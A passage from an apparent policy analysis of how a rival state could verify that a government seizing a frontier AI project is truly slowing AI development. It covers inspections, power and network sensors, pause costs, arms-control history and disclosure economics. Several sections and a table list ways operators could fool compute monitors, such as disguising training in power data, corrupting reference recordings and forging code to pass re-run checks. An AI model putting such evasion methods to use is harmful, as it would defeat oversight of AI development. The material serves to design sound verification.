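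A stronger check is to repeat some of the work. The project would save the code, the data and regular copies of the model for each declared job. Inspectors would pick a stretch of a job at random, and separate chips secured by both sides would rerun it from the saved copy. The results should match if the declared job was real, but two honest runs can differ slightly, which leaves some room for cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists another unsolved problem, which is how to detect code and data designed to fool the check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

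Re-running declared jobs can't rule out undeclared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting the results of secret work as they leave the building. Devices on every outgoing cable would turn the traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes at all. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but they could later choose some at random and require the project to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check it against the hash and the declared work. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of finding at least one.

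Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device wouldn't stop secret work inside the building, and it would be useless if someone could carry the results out on a drive, so inspectors would have to watch people as well as cables.

### Sensors, chips and staff

Sensors could show whether chips are training AI or doing something else. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested whether operators could deceive programs that classify a chip's work. By November, researchers had run several such tests.

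Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 GPU and fitted a detection program to recordings of idling and inference. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

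The method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips were doing during the recording. The experiment also used a tiny model on one chip, and no operator adjusted the disguises after seeing what the detector caught.

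A power meter for the whole building would be less intrusive, and could pick up the regular rise and fall in power use that conventional training causes. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter taking two readings a second caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at a real data centre with an uncooperative operator, and reinforcement learning may have a less regular pattern of power use.

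Chips can also provide evidence of how they are used. Some already have security features such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved software, and later versions might keep a trustworthy record of everything the chip runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that this will eventually allow the most precise checks, but warns of severe security problems, including reliance on suppliers that one side doesn't trust. A Chinese inspector would have good reason to doubt a record from an American-designed chip held by the American government.

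Interviews need no new technology. Scher and colleagues suggest talking to cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as researchers, since their accounts may reveal undeclared sites or equipment. Employees whose company the government has just seized may be afraid to speak, so inspectors should choose whom to interview, talk to them in private, and include former employees.

| Method | What it could show | State in late 2026 | Easiest way to defeat it |
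|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, seals and cameras | Declared chips are present and switched off | Usable with existing equipment | Keep other chips at a secret site |
| Logs | How much compute each job used | Records exist, but the operator can alter them | Understate utilization |
| Re-running samples | Declared jobs really took place | Pilot on one rack | Forge code or data that passes the check |
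| Network taps | No results of secret work are leaving | Designs and early pilots | Carry the results out by hand |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training | Tests on one chip and in simulations | Corrupt the reference recording |
| Features built into chips | What software each chip ran | Partly available, but not secure against a state | Tamper with the chip or its software |
| Interviews | Secret sites and false declarations | Available now | Coach or frighten the staff |

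Inspections due to start within a month of an offer would have to rely on counting, seals, cameras, simple meters and interviews. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise concludes that methods both countries could accept will need more research and testing. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that industry and government build a fully verifiable data centre. It expected that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking if governments made a deal before the technology was ready.

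The analyst should be suspicious if a government offers only verification methods that don't work yet. The government could promise perfect on-chip verification in three years and train AI models without interference until then.

### Why an honest government would limit access

If states avoid arms control because they fear the other side will cheat, a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do so because the inspectors would learn too much. Someone who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles can also see how to attack it.

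An agreement must therefore give the rival enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that it would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. Suppose the rival will slow its programme only if it has at least a 70% chance of detecting a secret training run. If the seizing government can safely grant access that gives an 85% chance, any arrangement that gives a chance between 70% and 85% will work. If it can safely go no higher than 50%, no arrangement will satisfy both sides, even if both sincerely want to slow down.

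In the model, two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. A sensor that reveals less can therefore be more useful than another team of inspectors. During talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. For the 1987 treaty, the Americans devised a sensor for one missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

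Inspections can also reveal weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed them partly because its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low and it was relying on other countries not knowing this. A government might refuse inspections for the same reason if the project it had seized was less advanced than its rival believed.

Model weights are the most dangerous thing an AI project could show an inspector. A government with either motive would guard them from theft, so a rule that keeps inspectors away from them is not evidence of either motive. Training methods need almost as much protection, and knowing the layout of a site's power and cooling would help a saboteur.

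IFP wrote that AI companies could not stop a capable state from stealing their weights. If that is still true after the takeover, inspectors add less to the risk of theft than the government may claim. But a government that has just put the weights under military guard would be very reluctant to let the rival's engineers visit the building.

### Data centres, weights and the "dead zone"

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the argument to technologies with both military and civilian uses. It examines how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart for 24 weapon technologies, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

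| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Limits with little or no inspection: warships |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Intrusive inspections possible: nuclear material | "Dead zone": anti-satellite and cyber weapons |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors must go inside. States accepted such inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they were concerned only about nuclear technology.

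Limits on anti-satellite weapons were harder to verify. During talks in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. By 1984, the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much about other American military and civilian systems, and no agreement followed.

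Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to limit its military uses to fail. Their argument is persuasive for model weights. An inspector can't tell from a file of numbers whether its owner will use it to write software or attack networks, and an inspector who could study the file freely could also copy it.

Data centres are more promising. The study left out components such as microprocessors, so it offers no direct evidence about limits on AI chips. To check a limit on training, inspectors would only need to find out how much training is taking place, not whether it is military or civilian. An ordinary cloud data centre would still be a bad place for inspections, because the same building may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces.

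The government can change that by moving other users out. Long-range missiles became easier to limit partly because the superpowers began to put them in silos, while civilian rockets stayed on open launch pads. A government that kept the seized project's training chips in buildings with no other work and no model weights would have much less to hide from inspectors. If it moved military users into those buildings just before offering inspections, it would be creating an excuse to refuse inspectors access.

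### Reading the terms of an offer

The analyst should ask what a racing government would have to stop doing when inspectors arrived. An invitation to visit at some future date would not require it to stop anything. A specific offer names the buildings, instruments, first date and people allowed to enter, so the rival can check within weeks whether the government has kept its word.

If the offer depends on the rival accepting the same inspections, a racing government could spend a year negotiating the details while it kept training its AI. An honest government could open a few sites to inspectors first and make only later inspections depend on the rival accepting the same.

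The choice of inspectors is just as important. Experts from the seizing government's allies would hardly reassure the rival. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral body could in principle report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else secret. But both sides would have to trust that body, which may be difficult given that the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection team in Iraq. As a workable compromise, the rival could nominate its own engineers and the seizing government could reject a limited number of them.

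As with a reciprocal cap, a racing government can offer inspections on terms it expects the rival to refuse. It may demand much more access than it gives, or ask for something that would expose the rival's weakest point.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival starts with a 20% probability that the takeover is motivated by safety. If 70% of safety-motivated governments and 60% of racing ones would say they welcome inspections in principle, such a statement would raise that probability only to 23%. If 40% of safety-motivated governments but only 5% of racing ones would admit the rival's engineers to every large site within a month, doing so would raise it from 20% to 67%.

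### Open Skies and the Semipalatinsk monitors

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The proposal, soon known as Open Skies, was fairly specific and would have let Soviet crews fly over America. But the Soviets already knew much more about American bases than the Americans knew about Soviet ones, because American newspapers and maps were freely available. Khrushchev called the idea espionage, and the Soviet government turned it down.

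Eisenhower sincerely feared a surprise attack, but he recalled years later that he had been sure the Soviets would refuse his Open Skies offer of mutual aerial inspections. The offer was weak evidence of peaceful intentions because an American government planning an attack could have made it too. Such a government would have gained a list of targets if Moscow accepted and a propaganda victory if it didn't.

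The Soviet refusal was also weak evidence of aggressive intentions. Khrushchev had been hiding weakness. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and their photographs showed far fewer bombers than the US Air Force had feared. That November, Moscow said it would consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres either side of the line dividing Europe, which would have covered much of western Europe and almost no Soviet territory. A treaty allowing such flights came only in 1992, after the Cold War.

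The Soviet Union made a better offer in 1986, during a halt in its nuclear tests. On 28 May, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July, American scientists were recording seismic data at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan.

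This offer was specific, took effect within weeks and did not require Washington to stop testing first. The Americans were private scientists, many of whom favoured a test ban, but they brought their own seismometers. These could detect an explosion from vibrations in the ground without revealing how the bomb worked.

The stations added only a little to what Washington knew about the halt, because distant instruments could already detect large explosions. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch their instruments off during the explosions. The Reagan administration continued its own tests throughout. But the stations did show that Moscow would accept American instruments on its territory, which it had long resisted. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, and in 1990 they agreed on the inspection rules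 that brought the 1974 limit on test size into force.

A power meter outside a data centre is the closest AI equivalent of those seismometers. The rival's engineers could install it without seeing a server, and they would learn much more from it about whether training had stopped than about how the project trains its models.

### What a refusal shows

Iraq's treatment of weapons inspectors in the 1990s shows how easily a rival can misread a refusal. Iraqi officials obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the country's weapons programmes. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, but by then it had given up the weapons the inspectors were looking for. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was mainly afraid of being overthrown. The security office also guarded him, the United States was helping his opponents, and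 the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact people planning a coup.

A racing government can also claim that inspections would endanger its security, so the analyst has to judge a refusal by what the rival asked for. The rival will learn more from a modest request than from one that almost any government would reject. Suppose the rival demands access to every room and every file, and 90% of safety-motivated governments and 98% of racing ones would refuse. A refusal would lower a 20% probability of a safety motive only to 19%. If the rival instead asks only for power meters and a count of the chips, and 30% of safety-motivated governments and 90% of racing ones would refuse, a refusal would lower the probability to 8%.

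A government that wants to slow down should make such a partial offer before anyone asks. It could open the gates, power rooms and switched-off racks at every large site to the rival's engineers, while keeping the engineers away from weights, code and research staff. The engineers would count and seal the chips that were off, and install meters on the power supply of every building where chips were still running. The government could take identical meters apart to check that they recorded only power use. Cooling and electrical staff could give private interviews, since they know how heavily the machines are used but don't know how the models work.

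The offer should start at once and run for at least 90 days without conditions. A racing government could accept it only if it moved its training to a secret site, so the rival would still need satellites and spies to look for such sites. If the government accepted meters at the sites it had closed but refused them at a large site still running, the analyst should treat training there as the most likely explanation until the government offered another way to check.

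## Pricing the capability a government gives up

Inspectors can confirm that a government has stopped training at a site, but the halt is good evidence of a safety motive only if it sets the government back further than one trying to win would accept. The analyst therefore has to estimate how much of its lead the government is giving up and how quickly it could regain it.

### The price of a pause

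The price of a pause depends on how long it lasts, how far ahead the leader is, and how much work continues in the meantime. A rough formula covers the first and last of these:

days of lead lost = length of the pause × share of normal progress that stops

A government that stopped all AI work for 42 days would lose 42 days of its lead if its rival carried on as before. If the government instead kept working at half its normal pace, it would lose 21 days.

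How much that matters depends on the size of the lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, a closed model first matched its scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Kimi came out a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

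An analyst who doesn't know how far ahead a government is should assume the longest plausible lead when estimating how much capability the government gives up by pausing. A government with a secret model can pause for longer before losing its lead than an analyst would estimate from its public models.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic showed how little a developer can give up by pausing when most of its work continues. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to other projects, including alignment.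 Customers kept their access to the current models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how the six-week delay would affect AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In the model, research and development continue, so the company can spend the six weeks improving its methods. By the formula, a postponement of 2.5 days out of 42 means that the delay would stop only about 6% of normal progress.

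| What stops for 42 days | Days of lead lost | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | 2.5 | 3% | 1% |
| Half of all progress | 21 | 23% | 8% |
| All AI development | 42 | 45% | 16% |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". It may well be substantial for Anthropic, whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months away. But an analyst in Beijing cares about the American lead as a whole, and OpenAI and Google were free to keep training. If a government seized one company and paused it while the others continued, the country might give up almost no capability.

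How much capability a government gives up by pausing a project also depends on the project's schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Neither had evidence, and without the project's internal plans, a foreign analyst would also struggle to tell whether a pause had delayed any work.

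Anthropic's second promise sounds smaller than its first but probably gives up more capability. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies again to every new model and slows the AI doing the research.

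These medians come from a model with very uncertain inputs, but an analyst who ranked the two promises by length would probably get the order wrong.

A racing government could use the six-week delay to look cautious while giving up little. It could lose three days of its lead and gain far more than that if its rival responded by pausing everything for a month. To be believed, a government would have to stop both research and pretraining at every domestic developer for long enough to use up a large part of its lead.

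### Ranking stronger sacrifices

A government can also give up things that it could not recover just by ending a pause. The table ranks several of these by how much a racing government would lose before it could recover them, taking into account whether the rival could verify that they had been given up. The times are illustrative.

| Sacrifice | What a racing government would lose | How quickly it could recover | Whether the rival could check |
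|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the training chips | Its main cluster | Perhaps nine months, to obtain new chips | Yes, its engineers could watch |
| Cancelling chip orders | Its next cluster | Many months, from the back of the queue | Partly, from the chipmaker's accounts |
| Relaxing export controls on the rival | More of its lead with each shipment | It could stop new sales but not recall chips | Yes, it would receive the chips |
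| Dispersing chips to other users | Its largest training runs | Weeks or months | Yes, by asking the users |
| Deleting the weights | The time needed to retrain, perhaps three months | At once, if it had kept a copy | No |
| Barring military use | Current military advantage, but no training time | A day | Hardly |
| Sharing safety findings | Very little | It would have little to recover | Yes |

Disabling chips comes first because replacing them would take time, even for a large state that could easily afford to. At an assumed $25,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $2.5 billion. An honest government could reduce its loss by destroying only the high-speed network equipment that joins thousands of chips into one cluster. Small groups of chips could still serve customers, but a racing government could not use the cluster for its largest runs until it replaced the equipment.

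Relaxing export controls would badly hurt a government trying to win the race, but a government that sincerely wanted to slow AI would also fear what the rival might build. This sacrifice therefore distinguishes the two motives less well than its size suggests.

Deleting the weights would rank much higher if the government could prove that no copy survived. Even if none did, the engineers would remember how they trained the model and could train it again.

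Barring the armed forces from using the model is good evidence in the first week that the government wants to slow AI, but it ranks low because a president could secretly lift the ban a week later.

Safety findings are the easiest thing for a government to give away, because even a government trying to win the race benefits if its rival avoids an accident. A government would give up more by publishing weaknesses in models its own agencies still used.

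### The Soviet halt in nuclear tests, 1985–87

No government has made sacrifices like these over AI, but there are some comparisons in the history of arms control. The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests resembled a pause in AI training, because the Soviet Union kept its weapons, scientists and test sites. It began on 6 August 1985, and Gorbachev extended it four times, according to NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. A chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that Moscow declared the moratorium over on 5 February 1987 and tested again on 26 February, almost 19 months after the halt began.

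Soviet leaders believed that their halt to nuclear testing put them at a military disadvantage. On 8 December 1986, seven senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a secret memo, which appears in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). They counted 23 American tests during the halt and warned that further restraint might harm Soviet security. But they also valued the halt's political effect. They proposed testing at about the old rate in 1987, to keep the credit they had earned abroad, and wording the announcement to put more pressure on Washington.

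Washington mostly saw the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests as a political move. In August, the CIA (1985) described it as an attempt to take the "moral high ground" and turn criticism towards the United States. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* objected that October that Moscow had stopped only after finishing its tests for the year. If so, the Soviet Union gave up almost no testing in the first five months. A White House statement of 19 December 1985, now in the Reagan Library, said that the Soviet Union had broken an earlier moratorium with some 40 explosions in several weeks. It didn't mention that President Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing well before those explosions.

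American satellites then photographed new holes and tunnels at a Soviet test site. *Soviet Reported Acting to Begin New Atom Tests*, a newspaper report from the time, quoted an official as saying that Moscow had been preparing to resume "from the very beginning". The digging meant that Moscow gave up less by halting, because it could restart sooner. But it was weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincere government would also have prepared to test again in case the Americans never joined.

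Some American analysts did recognize that the Soviet Union gave up capability by halting its tests. An analysis of 20 August 1986, in the Reagan Library's folder *USSR – Gorbachev Speeches*, quoted a Soviet general's remark that the side that stops testing "falls significantly behind" and noted signs of discontent in the Soviet military. It still concluded that Gorbachev had extended the halt mainly to encourage Reagan's critics in the West.

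Time magazine reported that the Reagan administration had dismissed the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing as propaganda, but began listening after Gorbachev offered, in a letter to Reagan on 5 December 1985, to admit American inspectors if the United States also stopped testing.

The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing proved easy to reverse. The Soviet Union carried out 16 tests between February and September 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. A government that pauses AI training but keeps its cluster ready should expect rivals to see the pause as similarly easy to reverse.

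### Gorbachev's troop cut of December 1988

Gorbachev gave up something much harder to restore. On 7 December 1988, he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, within two years, whatever the West did. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and to remove 10,000 tanks from Soviet forces in Europe. The withdrawals included assault troops and river-crossing units, which an army needs much more for invasion than for defence.

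The cut also hurt Gorbachev at home. The chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, retired the same day, officially because of his health.

Western governments welcomed the speech, but many officials stayed suspicious. NATO had recently counted about 51,500 Warsaw Pact tanks against 16,400 of its own, so the Pact would still have about two and a half times as many after cutting 10,000. The Soviet economy was also struggling, and a smaller army would save money. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, suggested that Gorbachev was trying to make trouble within the Western alliance, and the Bush administration spent its first months reviewing policy.

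Soviet tanks began leaving Hungary in April 1989, in front of Western reporters. In May, President Bush proposed limiting American and Soviet forces in Europe to 275,000 troops each, and in November 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact countries signed a treaty limiting tanks and other conventional weapons. The Soviet cut probably contributed to the proposal and the treaty, but communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe in the meantime, so nobody can say how much the cut achieved alone.

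This case fits the ranking best of the three. The divisions were useful for an attack, hard to rebuild quickly, and could be seen leaving. Even so, the other side needed months and physical evidence before it responded.

### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and in 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its secret programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

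Nixon's decision to renounce germ weapons was drastic, and the destruction of the stocks was permanent, but the United States gave up little. American planners saw little military use for the weapons, and the country kept its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A hostile American government might have made the same choice, partly to discourage poorer states from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

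Soviet officials also had no good way to check the American renunciation, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Ken Alibek, later a senior official in the Soviet programme, wrote that his colleagues had thought the Americans were only hiding their work better. The historian Raymond Garthoff argues that American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a secret weapons programme, which may have made the renunciation harder to believe. A government that exaggerates its AI abilities to frighten a rival could later have the same trouble convincing the rival it has stopped.

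Nixon's restraint may not have caused the Soviet expansion. Soviet scientists were lobbying for money for genetic engineering, then a new field, and might have got it anyway. But the case shows that when a government gives up a whole class of weapons, its rival may not follow.

### Why a real sacrifice may be disbelieved

Outsiders often doubt that a sacrifice was significant. Even people who badly want AI to slow down had this doubt about Anthropic's promises. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. An analyst in Beijing has less reason to be generous, and could also point out that Amodei called a full pause undesirable in the same essay that announced the delay, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

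People also judge others by their own conduct. Soviet officials who were breaking a ban readily assumed that the Americans were breaking it too. A state that would hide a cluster during a halt will probably assume its rival has hidden one too.

A rival may also not want to believe that a government is sincere. Accepting the Soviet test moratorium as sincere would have made it harder for the Reagan administration to justify its own tests to Congress and the public. But officials in the same government can disagree. When Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, some US officials thought it was propaganda, while Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz took it seriously, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

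A rival can also believe in a sacrifice and still decline to match it. Reagan said he refused the moratorium because the Soviet Union was ahead and the United States had to catch up first (The Press, *Reagan not ready yet*, 1985). That argument would have been equally strong if Gorbachev had been completely sincere. Continued training abroad would therefore not prove that nobody believed the seizing government.

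A government could make its loss easier to believe by publishing the training plans it was abandoning and by letting the rival choose which capability it gives up. If the government had four large clusters and the rival's engineers picked the one to disable, it could not just offer the one it was about to replace.

### Exploitation, and giving up capability in steps

A government that gives up a lot of capability on its own may lose its lead to its rival. A government with a 93-day lead that halted completely for six months would end up about three months behind, and the rival might feel no obligation to wait. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes both companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. History gives this concern some support. The United States kept testing throughout the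 Soviet moratorium, and the Soviet Union built more biological weapons after Nixon gave them up.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed an answer in 1962. A state could announce a series of concessions, carry out the first on schedule without demanding anything in return, and make the later ones larger if the other side responded. If the other side took advantage, the state would stop, having lost only a little. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a ban on such tests in August, although the Cuban missile crisis had probably made both sides readier to agree.

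Small steps are weak evidence that a government means to slow AI, because a government trying to win the race could take them too without losing much. Quek's experiments also gave some reason to think that one large gesture is more convincing than several small ones. Each step therefore has to be large enough to hurt a government trying to win, but small enough that a government trying to slow AI could survive it if the rival did nothing.

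Suppose the government has one cluster of 100,000 chips, and its next training run needs all of them for 90 days. If the work divides evenly among the chips, disabling 25,000 would stretch the run to 120 days, a delay of 30 days, or about a third of a 93-day lead. A racing government might accept that in the hope of tricking its rival into a longer pause. Disabling another 25,000 would stretch the run to 180 days, for a total delay of 90 days. Few racing governments would risk almost their entire lead, so the second step is much stronger evidence that the government means to slow AI. But an honest government should take it only after the rival has done something comparable.

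Waiting periods can also increase in steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a legislature require developers to test each new model for 10 days before using it internally for anything else, and perhaps raise that to 90. The period would begin when the developer filed a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 14-day wait might erase about 40% of a 93-day lead by the time superintelligence arrived, while a 60-day wait would more than erase it. A government could therefore start with 14 days on its own and offer to go to 60 if its rival did the same.

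Lifland would start with a larger step, pausing all AI research and development to "signal seriousness to China", and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This would be more convincing than a gradual start, and a month-long pause would use up about a third of a 93-day lead. But a pause leaves the chips in place, so the rival might see it as another test moratorium that the leader could end whenever it wanted.

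A government that wants to be believed could combine the two approaches. It could stop all frontier research in the country for a month and, in that time, disable a quarter of its training chips in front of the rival's engineers. Together these steps would shorten a 93-day lead by up to 60 days, so the government would still be slightly ahead if the rival did nothing. It should say in advance what the rival would have to do, and by what date, for the government to disable another quarter of the chips.

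## What to infer from secrecy and silence

Many governments would show a rival much less than disabled chips and published training plans. They might refuse to explain a takeover, or try to hide that it had happened. A rival would usually, and with some reason, read such secrecy as a sign of a race. How strong a sign it is depends on whether a government that had really stopped the project could have proved it.

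A hidden takeover should worry the rival more than an open but unexplained one. A racing government that hides its takeover gains months of training before anyone responds. A government that wants to slow AI gains less from hiding, and it would struggle to stop every other AI company in the country without anyone noticing. Suppose 40% of racing governments would try to hide the takeover, but only 10% of safety-motivated ones would. A rival that started with a 20% probability of a safety motive and then discovered a hidden takeover should lower that probability to about 6%.

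Ambiguous control is weaker evidence of motive. Beijing guides its AI companies informally whatever its purpose, so an American analyst who finds an official in a company's offices but no published order learns little about why the official is there. An analyst who already assumes that Chinese companies serve the state would probably still conclude that Beijing is racing.

### Why a government with good news should disclose it

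The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), explained why buyers should distrust a seller who keeps quiet about quality. Sellers with good products gain by proving their quality, so those who stay silent probably have worse products.

The same reasoning applies to a seized AI project. Suppose the government is equally likely to be training at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the old level, and always wants its rival to think the figure is low. It can prove the true figure or say nothing, but it can't fake the proof. If governments at all five levels stayed silent, the rival would guess the average, 50%. Those at 0% and 25% would do better by disclosing, and once they did, the average among the silent ones would rise.

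| Governments still silent | Rival's guess about a silent government | Who then gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 0 and 25 |
| 50, 75, 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 75, 100 | 87.5 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | Nobody |

By the end, only the government that hasn't slowed at all stays silent, and the rival knows it. Economists call this process unravelling. Governments don't need to disclose in stages, because each can work through the steps in advance.

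Unravelling requires proof that the rival can check. A press release claiming 25% would achieve nothing, since a government at 100% could issue the same one. Disclosure must also have fairly small downsides for the government, and the rival must know that the government could have disclosed. After a takeover, all of these conditions could fail.

### Governments that cannot disclose

In Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), investors can't tell whether a company's managers have any information to disclose, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers who know nothing. A rival state may face the same uncertainty about a government that has just seized an unfamiliar project. The government may not yet know which computing jobs are running, or it may know but be unable to prove it.

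Suppose half of all governments can't disclose and the rival can't tell which ones. Of ten governments, two are at each of five training levels, and one of each pair can't disclose. The governments that can disclose do so at 0%, 25% and 50% of the old level, but stay silent at 75% and 100%. Together with the five that can't disclose, that makes seven silent governments, training at 0, 25, 50, 75, 75, 100 and 100% of the old level, an average of about 61%.

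The rival's estimate that the takeover is meant to win a race should therefore rise only modestly, from 50% to 61%. One of the seven silent governments has stopped completely, so the chance of a complete halt falls from 20% to about 14%. An analyst who took silence as proof of racing would be badly wrong about some governments.

| Share of governments unable to disclose | Best estimate of training at a silent government |
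|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 52% |

A government's silence should count for more as time passes. In the first two days after a takeover, perhaps 90% of governments would have nothing they could prove. After two months, hardly any could still be looking for the project's logs, so silence would be much stronger evidence that the government means to race.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) deals with companies that could disclose information but would be harmed by doing so, for example because it would help a competitor. Suppose that, in the example of the five governments, disclosure harms a government as much as a 70-point rise in the rival's estimate would. Then even the government that has stopped completely stays silent, because disclosure would lower the rival's estimate by only 50 points. All five stay silent, and the rival can infer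 nothing from it. If the harm is equivalent to only 10 points, every government below 100% still discloses, and the rival can again infer that a silent government is at 100%.

### Reasons a safety-motivated government might stay silent

The most obvious reason for a government to stay silent is to prevent theft. If it explains what frightened it, it also tells other developers what is possible and perhaps how to do it. It may also fear that news of a leading model being out of control could set off a run on banks or a crash in technology shares. Announcing where the model is would help a saboteur. Lawyers may forbid officials to publish trade secrets, classified findings or evidence in a court case.

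The analyst can test these excuses by comparing what the government hides with what the excuse covers.

| Reason for silence | What it justifies hiding | What the government could still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | How the model works and what it can do | How much power the training clusters use |
| Panic | Details of the accident, from the public | The same details, to the rival in private |
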